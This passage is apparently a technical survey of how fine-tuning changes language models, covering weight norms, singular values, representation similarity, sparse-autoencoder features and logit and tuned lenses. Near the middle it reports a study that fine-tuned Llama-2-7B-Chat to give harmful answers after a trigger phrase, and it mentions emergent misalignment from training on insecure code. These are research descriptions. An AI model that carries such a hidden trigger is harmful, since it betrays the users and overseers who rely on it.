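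Further training on a large specialist corpus produces a much bigger change. For four coding and mathematics models built from Qwen2.5 bases, the mean cosine similarity with the base was between 0.53 and 0.75. A model's weights therefore don't always stay close to those of its base.

### The layers that moved most and the layers that tracked improvement

Released models differ in data, recipe and size. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, avoided much of this variation by doing the training themselves. They took 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, and ran SFT on them in various combinations, usually with 1,000 examples. Of 1,070 runs, 1,059 finished. They report results mainly for ten of the base models, on 12 benchmarks.

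The researchers then tested, at each depth, whether runs with larger weight changes also improved more in accuracy. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but the correlation with improvement peaked about 60 percent of the way through the network, around layer 19 in a 32-layer model. This correlation held for each base model separately. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the largest changes are not the most consequential.

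Harada and colleagues don't say which norm they used. This matters little for the correlation, at least within one base model. All runs from that model start from the same matrices, so dividing by the number of weights or by the original norm rescales every run's value at a given depth by the same factor. The finding that the profile rises toward the output is less certain, because a different norm could change the profile's shape.

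Harada and colleagues also found a change at the same depth in the models' activations. They ran 9,974 training prompts through each model and recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt, at each layer. They then estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how they spread out. Base and tuned models had nearly the same dimensionality in the lower half of the network. From about 60 percent depth onward, it was higher in the tuned models for every base model except Yi1.5-9B. They conclude that updates in the middle layers expand the space the model uses to represent its inputs.

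The two measures point to the same depth, which strengthens the evidence, but both are correlational. The choice of dataset could affect both the weight change and the improvement. For example, training on the FLAN datasets lowered most scores. If it also moved the middle layers less than training on other datasets did, the correlation would appear even if those layers played no special role in the improvement. Ruling this out would require training or restoring the middle layers on their own.

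### Stretching and rotation inside each matrix

A norm reduces a matrix to one number. Singular value decomposition keeps more of the structure by writing the matrix as $W = U \Sigma V^{T}$. $U$ and $V$ contain matching sets of perpendicular directions, one for inputs and one for outputs. The singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the matrix stretches an input along each pair of directions.

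In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) found that tuning multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor in every layer. The factor was 0.90 or 0.91 for all seven types of matrix in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and between 0.995 and 0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The exception was the attention output matrix in models trained on long chains of reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1. Its factor was 1.36 to 1.41, while the other matrices stayed between 0.95 and 1.00. Multiplying a matrix's singular values by 1.4 changes the matrix by at least 40% of its original norm, so a ranking by relative change would probably put this matrix first.

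To test the idea, He and Cao replaced each tuned matrix's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a single rounded factor. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct then scored 85.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 85.1 before. When they used singular values from a separately pretrained model instead, the score fell to zero. With the base model's scaled values, the reasoning version improved from 62.9 to 69.5 percent. But the test cut replies off at 1,024 tokens and the altered model wrote shorter ones, so it may have scored higher because it finished more of its answers.

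The second regularity is that the two sets of directions rotate together:

$$W_{\mathrm{tuned}} \approx (U_{\mathrm{base}}\,Q)\,(\alpha\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{base}})\,(V_{\mathrm{base}}\,Q)^{T}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the shared factor and $Q$ is the shared rotation. When He and Cao undid the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, the models produced nonsense. When they rebuilt that side using the rotation from the other side, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct recovered to 84.5 percent on GSM8K.

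He and Cao think the shared rotation encodes what post-training teaches, but any small change to a matrix might produce something similar. When two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change can rotate their directions a long way. The input and output directions have to rotate together, because otherwise the whole matrix would have changed a lot. He and Cao's control was a separately pretrained model, whose weights are much further away. A random change of the same size as the real one would be a stricter test. A small change would also explain factors as close to 1 as Llama's, but not factors of 0.90 or 1.4.

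He and Cao also conclude that supervised training and reinforcement learning have essentially the same effect on the parameters. But Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Path Not Taken* that, in Qwen3-8B, supervised training rotated the leading directions much more than reinforcement learning did, and shifted the singular values more. Both findings can be true, because He and Cao mostly measured whether the left and right singular vectors rotate alike, while Zhu and colleagues measured how far they rotate.

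### How the training setup shapes the numbers

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam updates each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \delta}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_t$ a running average of the squared gradient, and $\delta$ a tiny constant. The division largely cancels the size of the gradient, so a weight with large gradients and one with small gradients take steps of similar length.

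How far a weight moves under Adam depends mostly on whether its steps add up. For full fine-tuning, Harada and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and made ten passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 310 steps. With these settings, a weight that Adam pushed in the same direction at every step would move about 0.003, while one pushed in a random direction each time would typically end up about 0.0002 from where it started. A large change therefore mostly indicates that the gradient kept its sign, which doesn't necessarily mean that it mattered a lot to the loss.

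This fits a negative result from Wang, who measured each layer's gradient in base Gemma-2-2B on 12 short texts and compared it with how far the layer had diverged in the instruct version. The correlation was −0.12, effectively zero. But the texts were generic English, and gradients on Google's tuning data may have varied differently across layers.

Weight decay adds movement unrelated to the training examples. In the common variant AdamW, each step also shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay setting. With $\eta = 0.00001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, 10,000 steps shrink all the weights by 1 percent, a relative change of 0.01 in every matrix. This alone is close to the total change Wang measured for Qwen2.5-3B. Weight decay would produce a uniform factor like the 0.90 in Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, but reaching 0.90 at these settings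 would take about 105,000 steps. Harada and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so it can't explain their profile.

Rounding can completely hide a change in a weight. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight in the middle of its rounding interval must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Near 0.001, the spacing is 16 times finer. The same change can therefore alter the stored value of a small weight but be lost to rounding in a large one, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains.

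If training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, small steps accumulate there and eventually show up in the bf16 version. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), more than 99 percent of a 30-billion-parameter model's bf16 weights were unchanged after a typical reinforcement-learning update, and the sparsity arose when the weights were converted to bf16. Without a 32-bit copy, the small steps are lost. Altaf mistakenly trained this way in a first round of experiments, and between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed.

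Precision also affects comparisons between training methods. Zhu and colleagues counted the bf16 weights that were identical before and after training in published models. Supervised training left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so these percentages do not by themselves show that reinforcement learning edits a small, specific part of the network.

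The locations of the visible changes follow a pattern that seems to come from the base model. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting point, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. For the query matrix in the 13th layer, the overlap between runs (weights changed in both, divided by weights changed in either) averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. A further experiment rearranged the weights in two layers of another model without changing its outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere.

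Altaf's experiments suggest that the shape of an update is also a poor guide to what the model learned. DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B produced an update of nearly the same shape, along the same directions, whether the preference labels were real or half of them had been swapped at random. The shape of the update also did not distinguish training on instruction data from training on Wikipedia text. Altaf therefore recommends comparing any alignment update with the update from a fine-tune that has no alignment content.

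With LoRA, Adam evens out the steps in the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ instead of in $W$, so the norm of the change in $W$ depends on how large $A$ and $B$ are. A depth profile from a LoRA run is therefore not directly comparable with one from full fine-tuning, even on the same data. The two methods can still produce similar behavior. When Harada and colleagues mapped their models by the probabilities the models assigned to benchmark text, LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly overlapped.

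### What a norm says about function

Weight differences are good evidence about a model's ancestry and how much a training recipe changed it. They can also reveal oddities worth investigating, such as the stretched output matrix in the reasoning models. They are much weaker evidence about which layers produce a behavior, because a large weight change can have little effect on behavior and a small one can have a large effect.

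A large difference in the weights can have no effect on what a layer computes. Wang multiplied the entries of a normalization vector by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and divided the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors. The two edits cancel, so the layer computes what it did before, but the relative change measured in the attention module rose by a factor of 7 to 23.

Two weight changes of equal size can have opposite effects. Altaf replaced a real post-training update with random noise, scaled so that each matrix moved by the same Frobenius norm. The two models would look identical in a table of these norms, but the noise cut GSM8K accuracy from 60 to 5 percent.

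Small weight changes can also have a large effect on behavior. Mistral-7B-v0.3's weights changed least of the eight models in Wang's comparison, by 0.6 percent on average. When Wang replaced every layer of the instruct model with its base version but kept the tuned embedding, final normalization and output head, the model wrote in the continuation style of a base model instead of the instruction-following format. Wang tried only 12 prompts, but the result suggests that much of this model's assistant behavior depends on a weight change of less than 1 percent.

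## Comparing the internal representations of base and tuned models

A researcher can find out whether a layer responds differently to a request after tuning by running both models on the same text, recording the residual stream after each layer, and measuring the distance between the two sets of vectors. This takes one pass through each model per text and no training.

### One score per layer

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ texts through both models. After a given layer, each model holds a vector at every token position. The researcher usually reduces each text to one vector, either by taking the last token's or by averaging over all tokens. Call these vectors $b_i$ in the base model and $t_i$ in the tuned model, and stack them as the rows of two matrices, $B$ and $T$. Three measures are common:

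$$\text{cosine} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{b_i \cdot t_i}{\|b_i\|\,\|t_i\|}, \qquad \text{mean shift} = \|\bar{t} - \bar{b}\|, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|\tilde{B}^{T}\tilde{T}\|_F^2}{\|\tilde{B}^{T}\tilde{B}\|_F\,\|\tilde{T}^{T}\tilde{T}\|_F}$$

A bar marks the average over texts, and a tilde marks a matrix after subtracting that average from every row. Cosine similarity compares the direction of each text's vector in the two models. Mean shift is the distance between the two models' averages. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the texts' vectors are arranged relative to one another in the two models, and it equals 1 when the arrangements are the same.

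The measures can disagree completely. For example, in a two-dimensional residual stream, the base model might represent three texts as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the tuned model might represent them as (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), which is the same triangle rotated by 90 degrees. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for each text is 0, as low as for unrelated vectors, but the mean shift is 0 and CKA is 1, the same values as if tuning had changed nothing.

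| Change to every tuned vector | Cosine similarity | Mean shift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the same positive number | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Add the same vector | changes | changes | unchanged |
| Apply the same rotation | changes | usually changes | unchanged |

CKA ignores rotation, which makes sense for comparing two networks pretrained separately, but a tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model. Because the next layer's weights respond to particular directions, a rotation changes what that layer computes unless its weights rotate to match. Cosine similarity can therefore detect real changes between a base and a tuned model that CKA misses.

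### High similarity until the last layers

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied all three measures to OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and to Mistral-7B-v0.1. They chose these families because each has a version tuned with SFT alone, which keeps preference tuning out of the comparison. They used up to 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets, including MMLU, GSM8K and WikiText, and averaged each text's vectors over its tokens.

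In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Cosine similarity also fell in the late layers. Mean shift stayed below 1 in most layers and rose steeply over the last five to more than 12. However, the mean shift result is given for 40 layers, which fits the 13-billion-parameter model better.

The spike in mean shift is hard to interpret because the vectors also get longer. Zhao, Gong and colleagues found that the representations of both base and tuned models become concentrated in a few directions with very large values in the last fifth of the network. If every vector grows, the same proportional difference produces a larger mean shift. CKA and cosine similarity do not have this problem.

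*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between pairs of different trained language models, so a score of 0.94 means OLMo 2's last layer is still very similar before and after SFT. But pairs of untrained, randomly initialized models scored 0.864. Part of the reason may be that CKA is inflated when there are few texts. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, it comes out at about $D/(D+N)$, where $D$ is the width and $N$ is the number of texts, which gives 0.80 for a width of 4,096 and 1,000 texts. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than random vectors, which reduces this inflation, but a high score alone is still weak evidence that two models process text alike.

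The late drop may have little to do with training a model to be an assistant. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on single tasks (sentiment classification, question answering or translation). These models' representations also changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers then used gradients and inputs with the key words masked to estimate how much each task depended on each component. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones the task depended on most.

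### Weight changes and block swaps in the same study

Zhao, Gong and colleagues connect the late drop to larger weight changes in late layers. They fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and computed the Frobenius norm of the combined change in each layer's four attention matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the norm was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose from the midpoint to over 0.10 in the last layer. The calculation excludes MLP weights, so the pattern could look different for whole layers. It also describes their own training run, while the similarity scores describe the released SFT models.

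Across the model's layers, weight change and cosine similarity had a correlation of −0.79. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate. The proposed cause is that gradients are largest at the output and shrink as they pass back through the network. If the run used Adam, which largely cancels differences in gradient size, shrinking gradients alone would not explain much of the pattern.

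The researchers also ran a causal test, replacing blocks of layers in one model with the corresponding blocks from the other. In one set of swaps on the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. A score of around 60 percent on all 14,042 MMLU test questions has a standard error of about 0.004. Comparing models on the same questions reduces that error, but these differences are still too small to rank the blocks reliably. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so a swap could change how the model follows instructions without affecting the score.

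Zhao, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are marginal, but they report a similar pattern on other datasets and models. They conclude that new information overwrites old features in the late layers and combines with existing knowledge in the middle layers. Their evidence for the claim about the middle layers comes mostly from a separate experiment in which they trained only selected segments of the network.

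### Three zones in Llama 2

In an earlier study, *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) found the main transition much nearer the input. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks together, such as translation and summarization, and trained a separate specialist model on each task. At each layer, they used CKA to compare the specialists with the base model and with the model trained on all the tasks.

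The base model became less similar to the specialists with depth. The multi-task model followed a different course, which the researchers divided into three zones:

- **Layers 1–9, shared:** for many tasks, it resembled the specialists less than the base model did. The researchers interpret this as general features that serve all tasks.
- **Layers 10–15, transition:** it became very similar to all the specialists.
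- **Layers 16–32, refinement:** it remained similar to them, though somewhat less so.

Other measurements were consistent with this division. From the transition layers onward, it took more dimensions to capture 99 percent of the variation in the multi-task model's vectors than in the base model's, and vectors from different tasks formed more distinct clusters.

This does not contradict the late drop in OLMo 2, because a layer could change a lot without becoming more like a specialist. Similarity to a specialist shows where information about a task appears, while similarity to the base model shows how much tuning changed the vectors.

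The zones are also less general than they appear in the diagram. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen trained one model with LoRA, and they could no longer identify a transition zone on seven tasks held out of training. Conventional language tasks also differ from the open-ended requests people make of an assistant.

### Following particular directions

Because a similarity score does not identify what changed, another approach is to find a direction associated with a concept in each model and compare the two directions. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an informal write-up, does this for traits such as sycophancy and power-seeking. For each multiple-choice question, the experimenter ran the model once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the answer that does not, then averaged the differences in activations across questions. The directions in the base and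 chat versions of Llama 2 7B started out almost identical and diverged over the first layers. For some traits, they then became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 around layer 11, so differences between the models do not always grow with depth.

Another approach uses the mean shift between base and tuned activations to measure a third model. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) subtracted the average activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from those of its instruct version at each layer, which gave a direction from base to tuned. Giordani then measured where a third version, made broadly harmful by further training on insecure code, fell along these directions. It stayed close to the instruct model in the early layers and moved toward the base model in the deeper ones. Giordani concludes that the harmful training erodes alignment. But a projection measures position along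 only one line, so a model that had moved somewhere new could also appear to be returning to the base.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked thousands of directions at once using sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognizable, such as a line break. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features arbitrarily, so the researchers trained one per layer on activations from all 13 checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run and kept it fixed. Each feature therefore had the same meaning at every checkpoint.

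A feature's drift is the change in its average activation between the first and last checkpoints. This table gives the largest drift found at each layer they examined, in a model with 28 layers:

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The researchers rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders, so longer vectors in late layers probably don't explain the rise. The sizes are less certain than the order, because the study elsewhere lists drifts of up to 0.81 for individual features and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was already tuned, so the results describe what reinforcement learning on mathematics adds to an assistant rather than how a base model becomes one.

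The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup. Du, Tang and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by adding their directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27. The share of replies with a properly marked final answer rose from 9 to 60 percent, compared with 53 percent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Changing activations at a late layer was therefore enough to produce most of the gain in formatting.

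CKA would not detect this edit. The edit adds the same vector to every activation, so CKA between the activations at that point before and after the edit would be exactly 1 on the same texts.

Drift revealed little about the reasoning. Disabling a small set of arithmetic features in the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, but strengthening them in the starting model produced only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

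### Change points inside a single model

CKA can also compare neighboring layers of one model, which requires no tuned counterpart. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, averaged each layer's similarity to the $k$ layers on either side:

$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{0 < |j| \le k} \mathrm{CKA}\!\left(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\right)$$

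$X^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors after layer $\ell$. A low $\delta_\ell$ marks a change point, where the representation changes quickly from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the change points were between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets tested, and the representation changed little after layer 15.

The researchers then fine-tuned five chat and instruct models on each dataset and restored small groups of layers to their weights from before fine-tuning. Restoring the layers around a change point usually increased the loss most. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the loss was about −0.85. The researchers call the layers around change points "data-oblivious" because mostly the same ones mattered for every dataset.

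Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that taught it to give harmful answers after a trigger phrase. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 35.0 percent with no layers frozen, 17.7 percent with five layers that had little representational change frozen, and 9.0 percent with the five that had the most frozen. Representational change therefore helped predict where this model would learn something new.

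It is much less clear that they predict where a base model changes when it is tuned into an assistant. For the Llama 2 7B base model, the corresponding correlations were weak, between −0.31 and 0.15. The strong results all come from further training of models that had already gone through alignment fine-tuning.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen's transition zone and the renewed similarity of the concept directions fall in roughly the same part of Llama 2 7B. Liu and colleagues found a change point there without comparing two models, so the shared location may reflect how Llama 2 processes text at that depth, and not necessarily where tuning changed the model most.

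### Inherited differences, chat templates and dominant directions

Suppose the vectors of the two models differ after layer 20. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the difference is a running total:

$$t^{(20)} - b^{(20)} = \left(t^{(0)} - b^{(0)}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{20}\left(u_t^{(k)} - u_b^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $u^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds in each model, and layer 0 is the embedding. The total includes everything carried over from layers 1 to 19, so a sharp drop near the output could begin as a small early change that later layers amplify. To isolate one layer, a researcher has to give its base and tuned versions the same input and compare what they add.

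The input format can also create differences between the models' representations. Tuned models are trained with a chat template, which may be rare in the base model's training data. If each model gets its usual format, the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of different input. If both get the template, the base model processes unfamiliar tokens, and if both get plain text, the tuned model may not behave as an assistant. Running more than one of these comparisons shows how much a result depends on the format.

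Comparisons of base and tuned models can also depend on who wrote the text the models read. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared the directions that represent a model's own uncertainty in a base model reading web text and in its instruct version reading its own chat replies. The directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities around zero in all 80 layers, although CKA was between 0.2 and 0.5. But when they kept the instruct model and chat format fixed and only replaced its replies with another model's, the directions were almost as different. Much of the apparent difference between the base and tuned models therefore came from whether the model was reading its own words.

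CKA also depends on the difficulty of the text. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared four base models and found that CKA between models was 0.962 on problems none of them solved and 0.827 on problems all of them solved. That gap is more than three times as large as OLMo 2's late drop, so a comparison of base and tuned models needs to use the same mix of texts at every layer, and studies that use different texts are hard to compare.

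Finally, a few directions with large variance can dominate CKA. Suppose vectors have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others, and tuning preserves the values along the first direction but replaces all the others with unrelated ones. The 99 changed directions hold almost half of the total variance, yet with enough texts CKA is still about $100^2/(100^2 + 99)$, or 0.99. A score above 0.98, like those in most of OLMo 2's layers, therefore does not rule out extensive changes along directions with low variance.

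Real models have this kind of imbalance. Liu and colleagues found that the top three principal components, the directions of greatest variance, accounted for most of the CKA pattern in the models they studied. They removed the top component, which has the most weight in CKA, at a change point. After the removal, 87 percent of answers kept their meaning, and most of the changes were to wording or opening phrases.

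Behavior can also change a lot while CKA barely changes. *PRISM* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. CKA stayed above 0.998 for three models on three kinds of text, but the pass rate of one of them on held-out mathematics problems rose from about 44 to 66 percent. That model was Llama-3.1-8B with additional training before the reinforcement learning.

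## Decoding predictions layer by layer

A lens converts the residual stream at any depth into a next-token prediction, so a researcher can follow how the prediction changes across layers in a base model and its tuned version. A similarity score can show that layer 28 differs between the two models, but not how that difference affects the next token.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final normalization and output head $W_U$, as if no layers remained:

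$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 32 predictions at each position, and the last one is the model's actual output. The method works because the residual stream is a running sum, so that, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surrogate Fidelity*, the lens reads a partial total. What it leaves out is everything the later layers would have added:

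$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u^{(k)}$$

Setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero causes little error when decoding layers near the output, but more when decoding layers near the input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) gives two reasons. The later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the output head an input unlike those it was trained on. Different layers may also represent the same information along different directions, which the output head then decodes incorrectly.

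The errors can be large. In two of the models Belrose and colleagues tested, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased toward some vocabulary entries until the very end of the network.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems by training a small translator for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and applying it before the logit lens:

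$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector approximates the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix converts layer $\ell$'s directions into those the output head uses. The model stays frozen. Training fits the lens's prediction to the model's final output instead of the true next token, so the lens can't reduce its loss by learning information the model lacks.

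*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens in a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the logit lens picked the right next token 3.0 percent of the time and the tuned lens 9.0 percent. After the eighth, the figures were 17.0 and 24.6 percent, and at the last layer both were 39.0 percent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's correction varied by model, removing an anomaly in the final layer of a Qwen model but not in Gemma-2-2B.

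A lens can also make a prediction look more settled than it is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the tuned lens learns to reproduce the final output, which may hide intermediate steps, and that neither lens shows whether the model uses the decoded information. Some causal evidence supports the tuned lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) copied activations from a sentiment question into Pythia-6.9B while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the activations were copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied past a certain depth. That depth closely matched the one at which the tuned lens showed the valid options filling the top ranks.

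Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens trained on a base model also works on its tuned version, using LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. They combined the translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own output head. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, this transferred lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On web-style text, its predictions were farther from Vicuna's final output than those of the Vicuna-trained lens, by at most 0.3 bits per byte. The transferred lens still did much better than the logit lens, so it is good enough for seeing what a tuned model is about to predict, but it may be too imprecise for measuring small differences between the two models.

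### Where the models part and where each one settles

A lens can answer two questions that are easy to confuse. One is where the base and tuned models' predictions part from each other. The other is where each model settles on its own final answer. Both need a distance between two predictions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

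The sum runs over the vocabulary. With a natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Parting is the divergence between the tuned and base models' predictions at the same layer, $D(p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{base}})$. Settling is $D(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L)$, the divergence between the predictions at layer $\ell$ and the last layer $L$ of a single model.

Take the moon-landing prompt again and suppose only two first words are possible, "People" (an answer) and "Explain" (another request). The tuned model ends at 90 percent for "People":

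| Tuned model's prediction | "People" | "Explain" | Distance from its final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 nats |
| After layer 26 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 nats |
| After layer 32 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first distance is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or $-0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$ nats. If the base model gives "People" 20 percent after layer 20 and 10 percent at the end, then at layer 20 it is only 0.04 nats from its own final prediction and has nearly settled. The two models are 0.22 nats apart there and 1.76 nats apart by the last layer. Their predictions diverge gradually, even though the base model settles much earlier than the other.

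A more confident final prediction can make a model seem to settle later, even if its middle layers predict exactly the same thing. In the example, if the tuned model had ended at 99 percent instead of 90, the same even split at layer 20 would diverge from the final prediction by 1.61 nats instead of 0.51.

### Later settling in six tuned models

*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) measured how predictions settle across layers in six pairs of base and tuned models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each model received its usual input format, plain text for the base and the chat template for the tuned version. In all six pairs, the tuned model's intermediate predictions stayed farther from its final prediction than the base model's did through much of the network.

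To address the problem described above, Zhou matched token positions where the two models' final predictions had similar confidence, entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) and margin between the top two tokens. The tuned models were still farther from their final predictions in the late layers, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens.

The logit-lens figure is the safer of the two, because the other depends on how well each lens fits its model. Assuming roughly four bytes per token, the worst transfer error Belrose and colleagues found is about 0.8 nats, as large as the whole gap, so this kind of comparison needs a separate lens for each model. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) uses separate lenses for Llama-3-8B and its instruct version, but it compares right and wrong answers within each model rather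 than comparing the two models.

Zhou also used two statistics that don't refer to the final prediction, with both models reading the same tokens. The tuned models' predictions changed more from one layer to the next, and their top token changed an average of 0.2 more times in the remaining layers. Like the main measure, these statistics describe how predictions settle, not where the two models diverge. Lin and colleagues used token ranks to compare the two models directly, but only at the output. A lens could extend that comparison to every layer, but each model has its own output head, so some of the measured difference could come from the heads.

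### How much comes from the template and the text

Settling depth depends on what a model is predicting. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation settle early and that the first token of a multi-token fact settles later than the rest. A base model and a tuned model could therefore differ in settling depth simply because they write different replies.

Zhou controlled for this in four of the families by having the tuned model write one reply per prompt and then running exactly those tokens through three setups: the base model, the tuned model with its chat template and the tuned model without it. A second run used text written by the base model. The table gives the tuned model's extra distance from its final prediction in the late layers, in nats with the logit lens:

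| Who wrote the text | Tuned model's input | Same positions | After matching endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Chat template | +1.181 | +0.548 |
| Tuned model | No template | +0.549 | +0.202 |
| Base model | Chat template | +0.610 | +0.025 |
| Base model | No template | +0.429 | +0.012 |

Removing the template cut the gap on the tuned model's own replies by more than half but did not eliminate it. Zhou regards the template as part of the trained interface, which is reasonable for describing how these models run in practice. The smaller figures, measured without the template, are more relevant for locating a change in the weights, because the template also changes the input.

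The last two rows are more troubling because matching the endpoints on text from the base model reduced the gap almost to zero. Without the template, the confidence interval ran only from −0.040 to +0.064. Zhou warns that the matching was less exact here and treats this run as only weak support. Still, tuned models may settle late mainly when they process replies like their own.

### Moving MLPs between the models

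To find which layers cause the delay, Zhou moved blocks of MLPs between the base and tuned versions of five families. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was left out of these averages because it routes each token to a few of many small MLPs, which makes a swap hard to interpret. Each block covered about 40 percent of the depth, and the blocks overlapped. In Llama 3.1 8B, counting from 0, they were layers 0–12, 9–21 and 19–31. The token history stayed fixed, and the outcome was the average distance from the final prediction over the last fifth of the layers:

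| Change | Early MLPs | Middle MLPs | Late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Grafting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model made its predictions settle later, and the reverse graft made the tuned model's predictions settle earlier. Both effects had the same direction in all five model families, but their sizes varied a lot. The graft into the base model added 0.115 nats in Mistral and 0.609 in Gemma.

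A mismatch between early and late layers probably doesn't explain the changed predictions by itself, because it would likely push both models in the same direction, and here they moved in opposite directions. Zhou tested whether any change to the late layers would have a large effect because they sit so close to the output. Replacing the real difference with matched random perturbations of the residual stream, on 120 prompts per family, added 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real late graft.

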